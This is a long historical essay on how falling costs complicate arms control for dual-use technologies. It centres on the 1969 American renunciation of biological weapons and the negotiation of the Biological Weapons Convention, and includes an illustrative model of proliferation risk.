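# Arms control for dual-use technologies as they become cheaper and more widely available

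## Why falling costs create an arms control problem

Arms control limits, by treaty or national law, which weapons states may build, keep, sell or use. Its most famous agreements, the American and Soviet treaties on long-range nuclear missiles, covered weapons so expensive that two governments owned nearly all of them. Other weapons come from technologies that also have civilian uses and get cheaper over time. Examples include germ weapons, missiles, drones, encryption software and, more recently, AI models.

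A government that can afford such a weapon today may expect many others to be able to afford it in ten years. It can build the weapon and use its lead while it lasts, give the weapon up on condition that others do the same, or keep it and try to stop anyone else from getting it. To choose, it has to guess how fast the price will fall and who will buy the weapon then.

*Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a secret CIA estimate, reported that cost was "becoming less a barrier" to the bomb. Uranium had become easier to obtain, technicians could be hired, and the spread of information helped newcomers avoid expensive mistakes. The CIA estimated that a minimal program, producing one or two small bombs a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test and $20–30 million a year after that. In February, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told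 President Kennedy that the cost might fall by a factor of two to five (Lavoy 2004, *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*). In March, Kennedy said publicly that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). The CIA was right that the bomb had come within reach of more countries, but the number of nuclear powers never rose to twenty.

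### Terms

A *dual-use technology* has both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) applications. For example, a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax for a bomb. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone is not very informative. Technologies differ in how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use, and in how widely armies and economies use them.

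*Proliferation* is the spread of a weapon, or the ability to make it, to more states or to non-state groups. India's 1974 nuclear test is a textbook example. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also applies the term to powerful AI that terrorists and rogue states can obtain.

A *prohibition* forbids all its parties to have or use a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for instance, bars every member, however powerful, from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. *Supply-side control* limits who can buy or learn what a weapon requires, through export licences, secrecy or control of materials. For example, a government may refuse a licence to ship centrifuge parts abroad. States that write a prohibition are bound by it themselves, whereas supply-side control mostly restricts the customers, and this difference causes much of the later quarrelling.

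*Verification* is how parties judge whether others are keeping an agreement, as when inspectors visit a reactor to check that no plutonium is missing. Dual use makes this harder. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004) argues that a germ weapons program needs virtually the same capabilities as a defensive laboratory or a legitimate civilian business, so an inspector may find nothing that proves guilt.

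A *chokepoint* is a scarce input or supplier that anyone seeking the capability must rely on. Synthetic DNA is one example. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) proposes screening orders for it, so that people who know how to make a dangerous pathogen still cannot get the material. This chokepoint lasts only as long as few people own DNA synthesis machines.

### What "cheaper" can mean

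People call a weapon cheaper when the equipment costs less, when making it takes less skill, when someone publishes the necessary information, or when civilian shops start selling the parts. These changes do not always happen together.

Equipment prices are the easiest costs to quote and misread. Koblentz cites an American congressional estimate of $10 million for a simple fermentation plant suitable for germ agents, and a small facility, also capable of producing them, that a Pentagon agency built in 1999 for $1.6 million. These were different kinds of plant, so the figures don't show how much prices fell. He also repeats a 1969 United Nations estimate of what it cost to cause one civilian casualty per square kilometre, which was about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear ones, $600 with chemical ones and $1 with biological ones. Koblentz points out that nobody knows how the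 UN's experts arrived at those numbers, so they are best taken as a ranking.

The cost of skill is harder to estimate. Much of skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and struggle to put in writing, so someone with a good recipe can still fail for years. Software may supply some of the missing skill. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021), a physician and Air National Guard colonel, imagines a program with the biological knowledge of an influenza expert, which would speed up the search for both treatments and weapons.

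Publication is close to irreversible, but it can matter less than people fear. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) observed that designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, yet counted only about two people who could end civilization with such weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Someone who reads a design still lacks the plutonium, warheads and missiles needed to do so.

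Civilian markets did the most to make armed drones available. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), cheap hobbyist drones, easily loaded with explosives, let the Islamic State launch attacks from the air. Nuclear analysts in 1963 had a similar worry about research reactors. Non-nuclear states already had more than a hundred running or under construction, and the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb looked almost the same as a peaceful program.

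The distinction matters in practice because an export licence can delay a shipment of equipment but does nothing about a published paper. Secrecy may protect a design, but it can't stop people from buying a drone sold in toy shops. Even when one cost falls, a would-be builder may not be able to afford whatever remains expensive. A crude capability can also be cheap while a serious one remains expensive. The CIA estimated that a program making 15–30 bombs a year would cost $600–700 million before its first test, and France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear program.

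### An illustration

A falling price could worry a government even if each new owner of the weapon is unlikely to use it. The arithmetic below shows why, using invented numbers that are not forecasts.

Suppose the cost of a weapon halves every year, so that after ten years it has fallen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the number of actors able to afford it rises in inverse proportion, 5 actors become about 5,000. Suppose also that each actor has an independent 0.1% chance, *p*, of misusing the weapon in any one year. The chance that all *N* actors refrain that year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

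| Year | Cost, as a share of today's | Actors able to pay | Chance of at least one misuse that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 40 | 4% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 160 | 15% |
| 7 | 1/128 | 640 | 47% |
| 8 | 1/256 | 1,280 | 72% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 5,120 | 99% |

Most of the damage comes between the fifth and eighth years of the decade, and the danger still looks tolerable when that period begins. A government that waits for clear warning therefore has little time left to negotiate.

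Sotos uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilization survives once many people can destroy it. He approximates the median wait until the first misuse as 0.7 divided by the product of *N* and *p*. With the invented numbers, the wait is about 140 years for 5 actors and about seven weeks for 5,000.

The step from cost to number of actors is the one for which there is at least some data. In his later essay Sotos counted the people and families rich enough to pay for a hypothetical weapon: about two dozen at a price of $50 billion, 228 at $10 billion and 2,755 at $1 billion. A tenfold fall in price, from $10 billion to $1 billion, thus brings in about twelve times as many buyers, which is close to inverse proportion. (These are private fortunes. The number of states runs out at around two hundred, so past that point the growth has to come from firms, groups and individuals.)

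The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If they fall by McNamara's factor of five instead of a thousandfold, the number of actors rises from 5 to 25, and the yearly chance is about 2.5%.

### What carries the result

This result depends mostly on the assumption that all actors are equally likely to intend harm, and that assumption is false. Koblentz writes that most states are satisfied with their security and position, and that only a limited number of terrorist groups hold beliefs that could justify mass killing with germs. If only one in a hundred of the 5,000 actors would consider misuse, the chance of misuse in the tenth year drops from 99% to about 5%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that groups that want to do harm also tend to be small, and that small groups get new technology later than large ones. This delay gives everyone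 else time to prepare.

Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* calls the fraction of people who would choose mass destruction if it were easy the "apocalyptic residual", and claims that some such fraction always exists. The people who seek out a weapon are also not a random sample. Sotos notes that if one actor acquires the means specifically to use them, the expected wait before they are used falls to nothing, whatever the thousands of others intend. Assuming that all actors have equal intent therefore overstates the danger from the average newcomer and understates the danger from the worst one. Even if only one actor in a hundred is willing, the yearly risk still rises about a thousandfold as access spreads, from 0.005% to 5%.

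Actors' decisions are not independent, which can make the chance of misuse lower or higher than if they were. McNamara's assessment of candidates, which Lavoy reproduces, rates Japan's motivation as "very low but depends on China" and India's as "low but depends on China", so a Chinese bomb could change the odds for both. If every actor waited for the same trigger, the chance of any misuse in a given year would stay at 0.1%, though the year of the trigger would be far worse than anything in the table. Conflicts between actors can instead raise the risk, and O'Shei (2012) describes a view that the danger lies in conflicts between nuclear states and grows faster than the number of states. Its holders compare two nuclear powers to chess players, four to a bridge game, five to a poker game and a larger number to Russian roulette. The CIA analysts of 1963 expected a new bomb to make its owner's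 regional enemies more prudent. They worried more about accidents, which need no intent, because safety measures are expensive and tempting to skip.

The assumption that money is the only barrier is the one the nuclear record supports least. The same table estimates that Canada could conduct a first test in one to two years, sooner than any other country that had yet to begin, but rates its motivation "very low". It rates the motivation of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself, "moderate to high" but estimates that it would need more than ten years. Neither country built a bomb. The 1963 estimate itself warned that political determination would probably matter more than wealth or skill. A year later, in the State Department memorandum *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Rostow (1964) argued that stopping the spread required addressing each government's specific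 calculation. Lavoy reports that when American analysts looked again in 1985, they found that the incentives to acquire nuclear weapons had been weaker than their predecessors thought, while the costs had mostly gone up.

The evidence on non-state groups is thinner and older. Koblentz wrote in 2004 that the very few groups motivated to use germs on a large scale had all failed to develop the capability. Those failures offer some reassurance that the need for skill is a barrier, but they don't show what happens once less skill is needed.

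The arithmetic also leaves out defence. Cheaper tools reach defenders as well as attackers. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) concedes this for adapting AI models to new tasks, but argues that attackers gain more on balance. In biology, attackers seemed to have a large advantage two decades ago. By Koblentz's figures, a new vaccine took eight to ten years and cost $300–400 million, while turning a pathogen into a weapon took two to three years.

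### Three reasons for acting, and an objection

A government can also try to push the price back up. McNamara defended the treaty of 1963 that banned all but underground nuclear tests partly on this ground, telling the Senate that testing underground would sharply raise the cost of a weapons program. (American atomic intelligence experts doubted that the extra cost would deter anyone.)

States give three reasons for going to such trouble:

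- A state that is ahead wants to preserve its lead, and a rule that stops others from catching up does that at little cost to itself.
- A wider spread endangers everyone, the leading states included, so all of them gain from a common limit.
- Some groups cannot be deterred, because they would welcome retaliation or expect to strike anonymously, and the only safe course is to keep the weapon out of their hands.

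The biologists Matthew Meselson and Joshua Lederberg pressed Washington with arguments of this kind about germ weapons. In practice the reasons are mixed, and an outsider can rarely tell which one is behind a proposal. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson, argued that proliferation threatened all countries and so gave them a common interest in halting it. Inside the government, officials could focus instead on who was ahead. McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, complained that a strict test ban would "freeze the present status" and preserve the Soviet lead in the heaviest weapons.

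Countries without the weapon have made McCone's complaint ever since, with better cause. A rule that takes effect when only a few states have a capability makes that inequality permanent, and the states that write the rule usually keep the capability. If the technology is dual-use, the other states may lose its civilian benefits too. The objection is weaker against a prohibition, which takes the weapon away from everyone, than against supply-side control.

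The objection is also practical. The same Committee on Nuclear Proliferation thought it unlikely that other countries would abstain indefinitely while the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race. The CIA expected China to refuse any agreement against the spread of the bomb and doubted that France or Israel would join. Its analysts still favored an agreement because they thought its mere existence would inhibit states outside it and strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb.

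## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whether or not other countries did the same. This was an unusual step for a state that already had them. Some biologists had argued for it because they thought germ weapons were dangerously cheap. They argued that if American laboratories perfected these weapons, countries that could never afford a hydrogen bomb might acquire a comparable weapon.

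The biological program that Nixon ended was small. It cost $36.4 million a year, according to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group for the president's advisers. The chemical program, which included tear gas and herbicides for Vietnam, was due to cost $172 million. About four-fifths of the biological program's money went to research and testing. The armed forces owned eight aircraft sprayers for spreading germs and had designed a missile warhead that they never produced in quantity.

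### Meselson and the price of anthrax

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy had recently created. The agency assigned him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead, so he visited Fort Detrick, the army's germ warfare laboratory in Maryland. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at the age of 94, Meselson recalls asking the colonel who showed him around about a tall building with fake windows. The colonel said that it held a 10,000-gallon reactor for making anthrax spores, and that anthrax would be a cheaper way than nuclear weapons to devastate an enemy's homeland.

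The colonel evidently saw anthrax's low cost as an advantage. Meselson concluded that the United States should never introduce a "super cheap strategic weapon". He reasoned that it was in the American interest for such weapons to stay so expensive that only the United States, or at most its allies too, could afford them. He asked himself what would happen if hydrogen bombs cost a dollar each. Making weapons of mass destruction cheaper helps poor countries much more than rich ones, which can already afford them.

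Meselson was recalling a conversation from about sixty years earlier, and his memory slips in the interview (he credits Ronald Reagan with an antimissile proposal from the Nixon years). Records from the 1960s support part of his story. He remembers the agency's director suggesting a study to McGeorge Bundy, the White House national security adviser, and Bundy telling the agency to do it itself. Adrian Fisher, a senior official of the agency, wrote at the time that it had been studying the subject since November 1963 at the adviser's request. Fisher's account is consistent with Meselson's, but it doesn't confirm what the colonel said. It also doesn't confirm that Meselson had worked out the whole argument that year, and people tend to remember their best arguments as more finished than they were.

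Meselson could get the argument to the president through Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard. He ran into Kissinger at the Boston airport shortly after Nixon had chosen Kissinger as national security adviser. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it on to Nixon and later told Meselson that it had made a big impression.

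### Lederberg's testimony

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, made the same case to a House subcommittee on 2 December 1969. He had helped discover how bacteria exchange genes, and feared that weapons designers would use the results. In *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man* (Lederberg, 1969), he told the subcommittee that nuclear weapons had favored the existing order, but that "germ power will work just the other way." Nuclear weapons require the most advanced industry, he said, so the great powers had kept them to themselves long enough to build a balance of deterrence and a security system based on non-proliferation. Military power had therefore stayed roughly in line with economic development.

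He then argued that the United States had nothing to gain from germ weapons. Nuclear deterrence already made a major biological attack by another great power extremely unlikely. Some officials wanted germ weapons so that the country could retaliate in kind, and he mocked the idea by asking whether it would have to answer an attack using anthrax strain B27 with the same strain. The effects of germ weapons were also harder for planners to predict than those of a nuclear bomb, whose damage can be estimated from simple physical measures such as the energy released. Nobody could test a strategic germ weapon without putting a large population at risk.

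So Lederberg's main fears were accidents and proliferation to smaller nations and insurgent groups. He would have been much less alarmed if the great powers could keep their work secret, but he thought they couldn't. An adviser to a would-be Hitler might well recommend germ weapons as a cheap and very risky way to become a great power, and would start by planting spies in the laboratories of countries with big budgets. Even without spies, the adviser could wait for the information to leak. Lederberg claimed that no security system expects to delay the leakage of vital information by more than five to ten years. Staff would leave for other jobs, and military services competing for money would leak results on purpose. An enemy might also capture secrets, as North Korea had when it seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* the year before.

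If everything the Americans learned would reach their adversaries within ten years, American research was helping to arm those adversaries. Lederberg called this research "akin to our arranging to make hydrogen bombs available at the supermarket." Even publications about laboratory safety, which he admired, would help an insurgent who might otherwise have been afraid to handle the germs.

How much this proves depends on how much other countries still needed to learn from American laboratories. Three weeks earlier, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had written that important parts of the technology were already public, and that a state with even a limited modern industrial base could make crude weapons, partly by adapting existing pharmaceutical plants. Closing the American program could hold back only improvements on those weapons, such as strains resistant to antibiotics. Lederberg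 was thinking mostly of improvements. He expected molecular genetics to produce agents against which there would be no reasonable defence, and thought they would suit blackmailers better than armies.

He also worried about accidents, which could happen even if every secret were kept. Germs had escaped from well-run laboratories before and would again, and a weapons program might eventually start an epidemic that spread across borders.

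Among other measures, Lederberg asked for legal commitments against secret germ weapons research, international laboratories to watch for dangerous organisms, and treaty commitments like those against the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear treaty lets a few states keep their bombs, but Lederberg wanted the nuclear powers to renounce germ weapons too. He prepared his statement just before Nixon's announcement and delivered it a week after, so it is good evidence of what the argument was but can't have influenced the decision.

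### What the policy review weighed

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird prompted the review that led to the decision. On 30 April 1969 he told Kissinger that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programs, the policy behind them and how they looked to the public. Kissinger then ordered a study of the whole field in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969).

Kissinger's own staff at the National Security Council condensed a draft of the study into ten pages. They described biological agents as "relatively inexpensive" and wrote that virtually any industrial nation could produce them. In other words, they accepted the factual starting point of Meselson's argument. They then laid out four options for the United States:

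1. Keep a full capability, including lethal agents.
2. Keep only incapacitating agents, which are supposed to make people ill without killing them.
3. Keep no weapons, but continue research for both offence and defence.
4. Continue research for defence only.

The staff judged these options by their military usefulness and the political damage they would cause. Germs were unreliable, and nobody could confine their effects to a target. They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliating with them would come too late to matter, since the country would first have to notice the attack and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. Incapacitating agents seemed useful only for striking first at an unprepared enemy in the third world. The staff considered the political damage unacceptable for lethal weapons and great for the second and third options. Every agency except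 possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favored research for defense only.

At one point the staff came close to Meselson's worry, writing that someone could secretly use germs to kill large segments of the American population and that the government would probably detect neither the attack nor the attacker. They concluded that the government could only improve public health and perhaps warning devices. They did not add, as would have been natural, that the United States could at least stop improving the weapon.

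The full report has the same gap. It mentions proliferation when summarizing a United Nations study and when discussing tear gas and the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using poison gas and germs in war, but not in its arguments for and against keeping biological weapons. It comes closest in a remark about a draft treaty that Britain had proposed, which says that if the United States gave up lethal germ weapons, it would be in its interest to have other countries promise the same. The remark treats other countries' restraint as something to seek after the decision, rather than as a factor in making it.

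*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the papers that reached Nixon. In a memorandum of 17 November, Kissinger gave him the arguments about deterrence, control, escalation and international law. Nixon met his senior advisers for an hour and three-quarters the next day, and the minutes record no one arguing that American biological weapons would help other countries get their own.

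The argument may have mattered to Kissinger without appearing in the documents. Minutes are incomplete, and he had Meselson's papers as well as the official ones. At a preparatory meeting on 30 October, he remarked that the low priority of the biological program was "a form of tacit arms control", which suggests that he had at least thought about restraint on more than one side.

Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons suggests that cost did not decide the matter. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had applied its warning about cheap, widely known technology to both chemical and biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because gas takes much larger quantities to cover a target and so makes a worse strategic weapon. Nixon's advisers treated the two differently because they thought chemical weapons deterred a Soviet chemical attack. Laird told the meeting that biological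 weapons had no such deterrent value.

Laird also had a reason to give up biological weapons quickly, because he wanted to protect the chemical program by separating the two. He complained that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare. The day before the meeting, he had told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare. Accidents, congressional pressure and criticism at the United Nations had already made both programs embarrassing. Given these other reasons, it is likely that the argument about cheapness helped make renunciation respectable and that the weapons' doubtful usefulness was the main reason for it.

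### The Joint Chiefs and the decision

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued to Nixon on 18 November for keeping the program. He said it deterred biological attack and gave the United States a modest ability to retaliate if deterrence failed. Agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could begin production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Since nobody could verify what an enemy had, the chiefs wanted to keep both the stockpile and the option of making more.

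The chiefs therefore saw the low price as a reason to keep the weapon, while Meselson worried that it would be cheap for everyone else too. They could both be right about the price. They disagreed about whether a cheap addition to the American arsenal was worth the risk that others would make cheap additions to theirs.

Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, questioned whether the weapon could do what Wheeler wanted. Symptoms might take two weeks to appear, and retaliation might take another two. Nobody knew how the disease would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. Wheeler did not argue much. Later in the meeting he said that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they would like a minimal defensive research program. Nixon therefore faced little opposition from the generals over giving up biological weapons.

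Nixon's formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced lethal biological weapons and all other methods of biological warfare. It confined research to defensive purposes, but allowed work on offensive aspects when needed to determine what defences the country required. It directed Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stockpile and the CIA to keep monitoring other countries' programs. It also associated the United States with the principles of the British draft treaty, without endorsing every clause.

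Nixon publicly justified the decision by warning that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics. He presented the decision as an initiative toward peace and hoped that other nations would follow the example. He did not mention cost, but if he wanted to keep germ weapons out of poor countries' hands, he had a good reason not to advertise how cheap they were. His public omission is therefore weaker evidence about his motives than the omission of cost from the secret papers.

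### Toxins

The order did not settle what to do about toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Botulinum toxin, for example, comes from a bacterium. Toxins could count as either biological or chemical weapons, because chemists could also make them without growing anything. The *New York Times* soon alleged that government agencies disagreed about the classification, according to a summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The classification had practical consequences because one of the two incapacitating agents in the American stock was, by Mauroni's guess, a toxin. On 31 December Kissinger ordered another study.

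In his interview with Statecraft, Meselson describes three options for toxins. The State Department wanted to renounce them altogether, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them however they were made. Laird wanted to give up toxins made by organisms but keep those made by chemists, and Kissinger recommended Laird's option to the president. Meselson points out that on a battlefield it would be hard to tell whether a toxin had come from an organism or a chemist.

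In February 1970, at his retreat in Key Biscayne, Florida, Nixon decided to renounce all toxin weapons. Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger that included technical material about artillery shells and toxins passing through the skin, as well as a section on the president's authority and credibility. That section was built around a line from a *Washington Post* editorial that asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. (Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas and was keeping the stockpile.) Kissinger later told Meselson that this section was the only part that had mattered to the president.

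The story is secondhand and depends on one man's memory, but Meselson had little reason to invent an account in which his own analysis hardly mattered. If it is accurate, he won the toxin decision by appealing to Nixon's wish to look consistent, and he seems not to have needed the argument about cheap weapons that he had for years thought unbeatable.

### Which premises require nuclear weapons

Whatever its influence in 1969, the argument can be judged on its merits. It needs the following premises:

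- **Other countries or groups could afford the weapon once someone had developed it.** This is a claim about technology and doesn't depend on who is making the argument.
- **A state's own research would help them get it.** This applies to any state whose program is ahead of what others already know. A state that is merely copying published work gives away very little.
- **The state has little need for the weapon itself.** The United States could say this in 1969 because it had nuclear weapons. A state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally might have no other means of strategic deterrence.
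- **The state benefits when mass destruction stays expensive.** A nuclear power clearly does. For a country that can't afford the expensive weapons, high prices mean that its rivals may have them while it goes without.
- **Giving up the weapon would make others less likely to get it.** This could happen because less information leaks, or because other governments follow the example. It doesn't require nuclear weapons, although a powerful country's example probably counts for more.

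Lederberg's own testimony shows how the case reverses for a weaker country. In it, an imaginary adviser to a would-be Hitler recommends buying biological weapons because of the same low price. A government without Hitler's ambitions could have made the same calculation if it feared a nuclear-armed neighbor. Lederberg's assurance that the nuclear powers had "absolutely nothing to lose" by disavowing them would have given such a government no reason to abstain.

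A state without nuclear weapons could still have good reasons to renounce germ weapons. If its poorer neighbors might acquire them too, it would share, on a smaller scale, the American interest in keeping them from spreading. It would also be exposed to any epidemic that escaped from someone else's laboratory. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that Sweden did high-quality research related to these weapons without any sign of wanting an offensive capability. But a state without nuclear weapons could not argue, as the United States could, that it already had a better weapon. To persuade it, the nuclear powers would have to offer some security in return or convince it that germ weapons wouldn't protect it.

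A government with nuclear weapons could also reject the argument. The Soviet Union had as little military need for biological weapons as the United States, and as much to lose if small states acquired them, yet it went on to build a large secret program.

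## Negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention

Britain had been pressing for a treaty against germ weapons for more than a year when Nixon gave them up in November 1969. British diplomats took the idea to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies negotiated alongside neutral and non-aligned countries. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

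The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it let states produce and stockpile them. Delegations argued about whether a new treaty would strengthen or undermine the Protocol, and whether it should cover only biological weapons.

The table lists the main proposals. The first proposal's number comes from CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, an index of documents and press reports, and the rest come from the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971).

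| Date | Document | Submitted by | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 1968 | ENDC/231 | Britain | A separate treaty on germ weapons |
| 18 August 1970 | CCD/255/Rev.2 | Britain | Revised draft of that treaty |
| 25 August 1970 | Joint memorandum | Twelve neutral and non-aligned states | Keep chemical and biological weapons together |
| 23 October 1970 | A/8136 | Soviet bloc | Revised draft banning both |
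| 30 March 1971 | CCD/325 | Soviet bloc | Draft banning only biological weapons and toxins |
| 5 August 1971 | CCD/337 and CCD/338 | Soviet bloc and United States | Identical drafts |
| 28 September 1971 | Annex A of the committee's report | Twelve states from both blocs | Final draft |

(The prefix changes because the committee took a new name in August 1969, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament.)

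### Why Britain wanted to start with germs

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's history *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1971) reprints the first British paper in full. Britain began with the faults of the Geneva Protocol. Many states had never joined, and many members, including Britain, had reserved the right to use the weapons against non-members and violators, so they could lawfully keep stocks for retaliation. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Protocol covered non-lethal gases, partly because its English and French texts differ. The word "bacteriological" was too narrow to cover all the microbes an army might use, and a ban on use "in war" might not apply to fighting that was not legally a war.

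Britain doubted that states could soon agree on stronger limits for chemical weapons. Police forces used tear gas, and armies had used poison gas on a large scale. Some governments thought they had to be ready to use it again because an enemy might. They would not give up their stocks without verification, which Britain thought was impossible. Biological weapons would be easier to ban because nobody had established that anyone had used them in war, and people found them even more abhorrent than gas. Britain saw a choice between a new treaty on biological weapons and no progress at all.

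The British paper mentions cost only once, when explaining why inspectors could not verify a ban. Britain argued that dangerous microbes had medical and veterinary uses and that anyone could produce them "quickly, cheaply and without special facilities", even in a makeshift laboratory. The low cost that alarmed Meselson therefore came up in the Geneva talks as an obstacle to a treaty.

The British delegation thought it "beyond the wit of man" to devise a fully effective system of verification. It proposed instead that experts under United Nations auspices investigate complaints, which it thought would keep the risks acceptable. That approach is reasonable only if a state that cheated would gain little from the weapons. The British case therefore depended on biological weapons having low military value, even though Britain mostly talked about how abhorrent they were.

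The British government also had domestic reasons to act. A delegate in the 1970 United Nations debate recalled that the London *Observer* had reported in May and June 1968 on research at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological weapons laboratory. The British public was also indignant to learn that American factories were making gas for Vietnam under a British licence. However, according to Time's *Toward the Doomsday Bug*, few diplomats thought the British campaign had a realistic chance.

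### The case for keeping gas and germs together

The Soviet delegate replied that Britain was reopening questions settled long ago. He said the Geneva Protocol might be destroyed with nothing to replace it. He wanted every state to obey the Protocol first and discuss ending production of chemical and biological weapons afterwards. Putting the Protocol first also suited Soviet propaganda, because the United States had never ratified it and was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. General Wheeler had called a similar Soviet proposal in July 1968 "obviously designed for other than serious negotiations".

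The legal worry was still serious. Much of the Protocol's force came from its broad wording and from the claim, which Sweden supported, that it had become part of established international law. A government that calls for a clearer rule admits that the old one is unclear, and others can then claim exceptions. Australia was already saying that the Protocol clearly did not apply to herbicides and riot-control agents. When Malta proposed that the United Nations study should specify the nature of the weapons, Hungary objected even to that, because states could then claim that any secret weapon left off the list was allowed.

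Many non-aligned states also worried that a treaty on biological weapons alone would leave chemical arsenals legal and remove the pressure to negotiate about them. In their joint memorandum of August 1970, the twelve neutral and non-aligned members insisted on dealing with both weapons together, and the General Assembly endorsed this approach in December. Mexico argued that unilateral renunciations of biological weapons, like that of the United States, would be enough while negotiators worked on a treaty covering both. This was a good answer to Britain's claim that the only alternative was to do nothing, but a government can withdraw a unilateral promise whenever it likes, and the promise does not bind its neighbors.

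Sweden also disagreed with Britain about verification. Britain had said that nobody could inspect every laboratory in every country. Sweden accepted that perfect control was impossible but proposed building partial control in stages, which would not require inspecting every laboratory. States would first publish more about their laboratories and report regularly on their stocks, research and staff. An international agency such as the World Health Organization could collect the information and look for suspicious trends. Other states could then question anything odd, and scientists might eventually visit the sites. Sweden thought visits would be easier to arrange for biological weapons than for chemical ones.

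### Lederberg's address

Joshua Lederberg addressed the negotiators on 5 August 1970, according to *Biological Warfare*, a shortened version of the address printed in *American Scientist*. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1970) circulated the full text as CCD/312, dated 27 August.

Lederberg told the diplomats that the chemist Gobind Khorana had recently assembled a small gene from chemical components. Making a small virus that way would be much harder, but he expected someone to do it within ten years, and researchers could then vary viruses at will. Khorana had worked in a small laboratory on a tiny budget compared with the cost of weapons, and a serious military program would work many times faster.

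He also repeated the warnings he had given Congress about leaked secrets and agents that had no defence. He added that military planners placed little value on germ weapons because nobody could predict their effects, so as far as he could tell, no country yet relied on them for its security to any significant degree. He thought this made it the best moment for a treaty, because if governments waited until the weapons were reliable, it might be too late to persuade the important powers to give them up.

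Lederberg argued that the low military value of germ weapons made an agreement possible, while the cheap and rapid progress of biology made it urgent. This argument doesn't apply to weapons that armies already rely on, and Lederberg did not try to apply it to gas. He warned that negotiating on germ weapons, tear gas and herbicides together would endanger agreement on all of them. He also pointed out that the Geneva Protocol left states free to retaliate with germ weapons, which encouraged them to develop more and more fearsome ones as a deterrent.

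His ideas about detecting violations have held up less well. He expected that a country could hardly keep a substantial program secret for long, because its own health researchers would soon learn of it. This was partly why he wanted more international medical cooperation. The large program that the Soviet Union later hid is strong evidence against his prediction.

The address does not seem to have changed minds immediately. On 25 August, the twelve neutral and non-aligned members submitted their memorandum, which demanded that chemical and biological weapons be dealt with together.

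### The Soviet change of position

The breakthrough came on 30 March 1971, when the Soviet Union and six allies submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The Soviet delegation said it still wanted to ban chemical weapons, but would accept a biological treaty as a "first possible step".

The committee's report gives no reason for the change. One likely reason is that talks on gas had stalled over definitions and verification, while the United States had already given up its germ weapons. A treaty without inspections also required little of a government that preferred to keep inspectors out. The other members recognized that a biological treaty was now achievable, and those who had wanted a comprehensive treaty accepted it as a first step.

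The Americans and the Soviet bloc settled the main text between them and submitted it on 5 August. Their two versions were identical except for the title, according to a note in the American copy, *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). According to press headlines in the CBW Events index, Britain refused on 6 August to sponsor the draft and, along with Canada, had proposed changes by 11 August.

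The British had reason to be unhappy, because several of their proposals had gone:

- **The ban on use.** Britain had wanted states to promise never to use germs in any circumstances. The Convention bans possession and leaves use to the Geneva Protocol, which Article VIII preserves. This met the Soviet worry about weakening the Protocol, but it also left in place the reservations that allowed retaliation.
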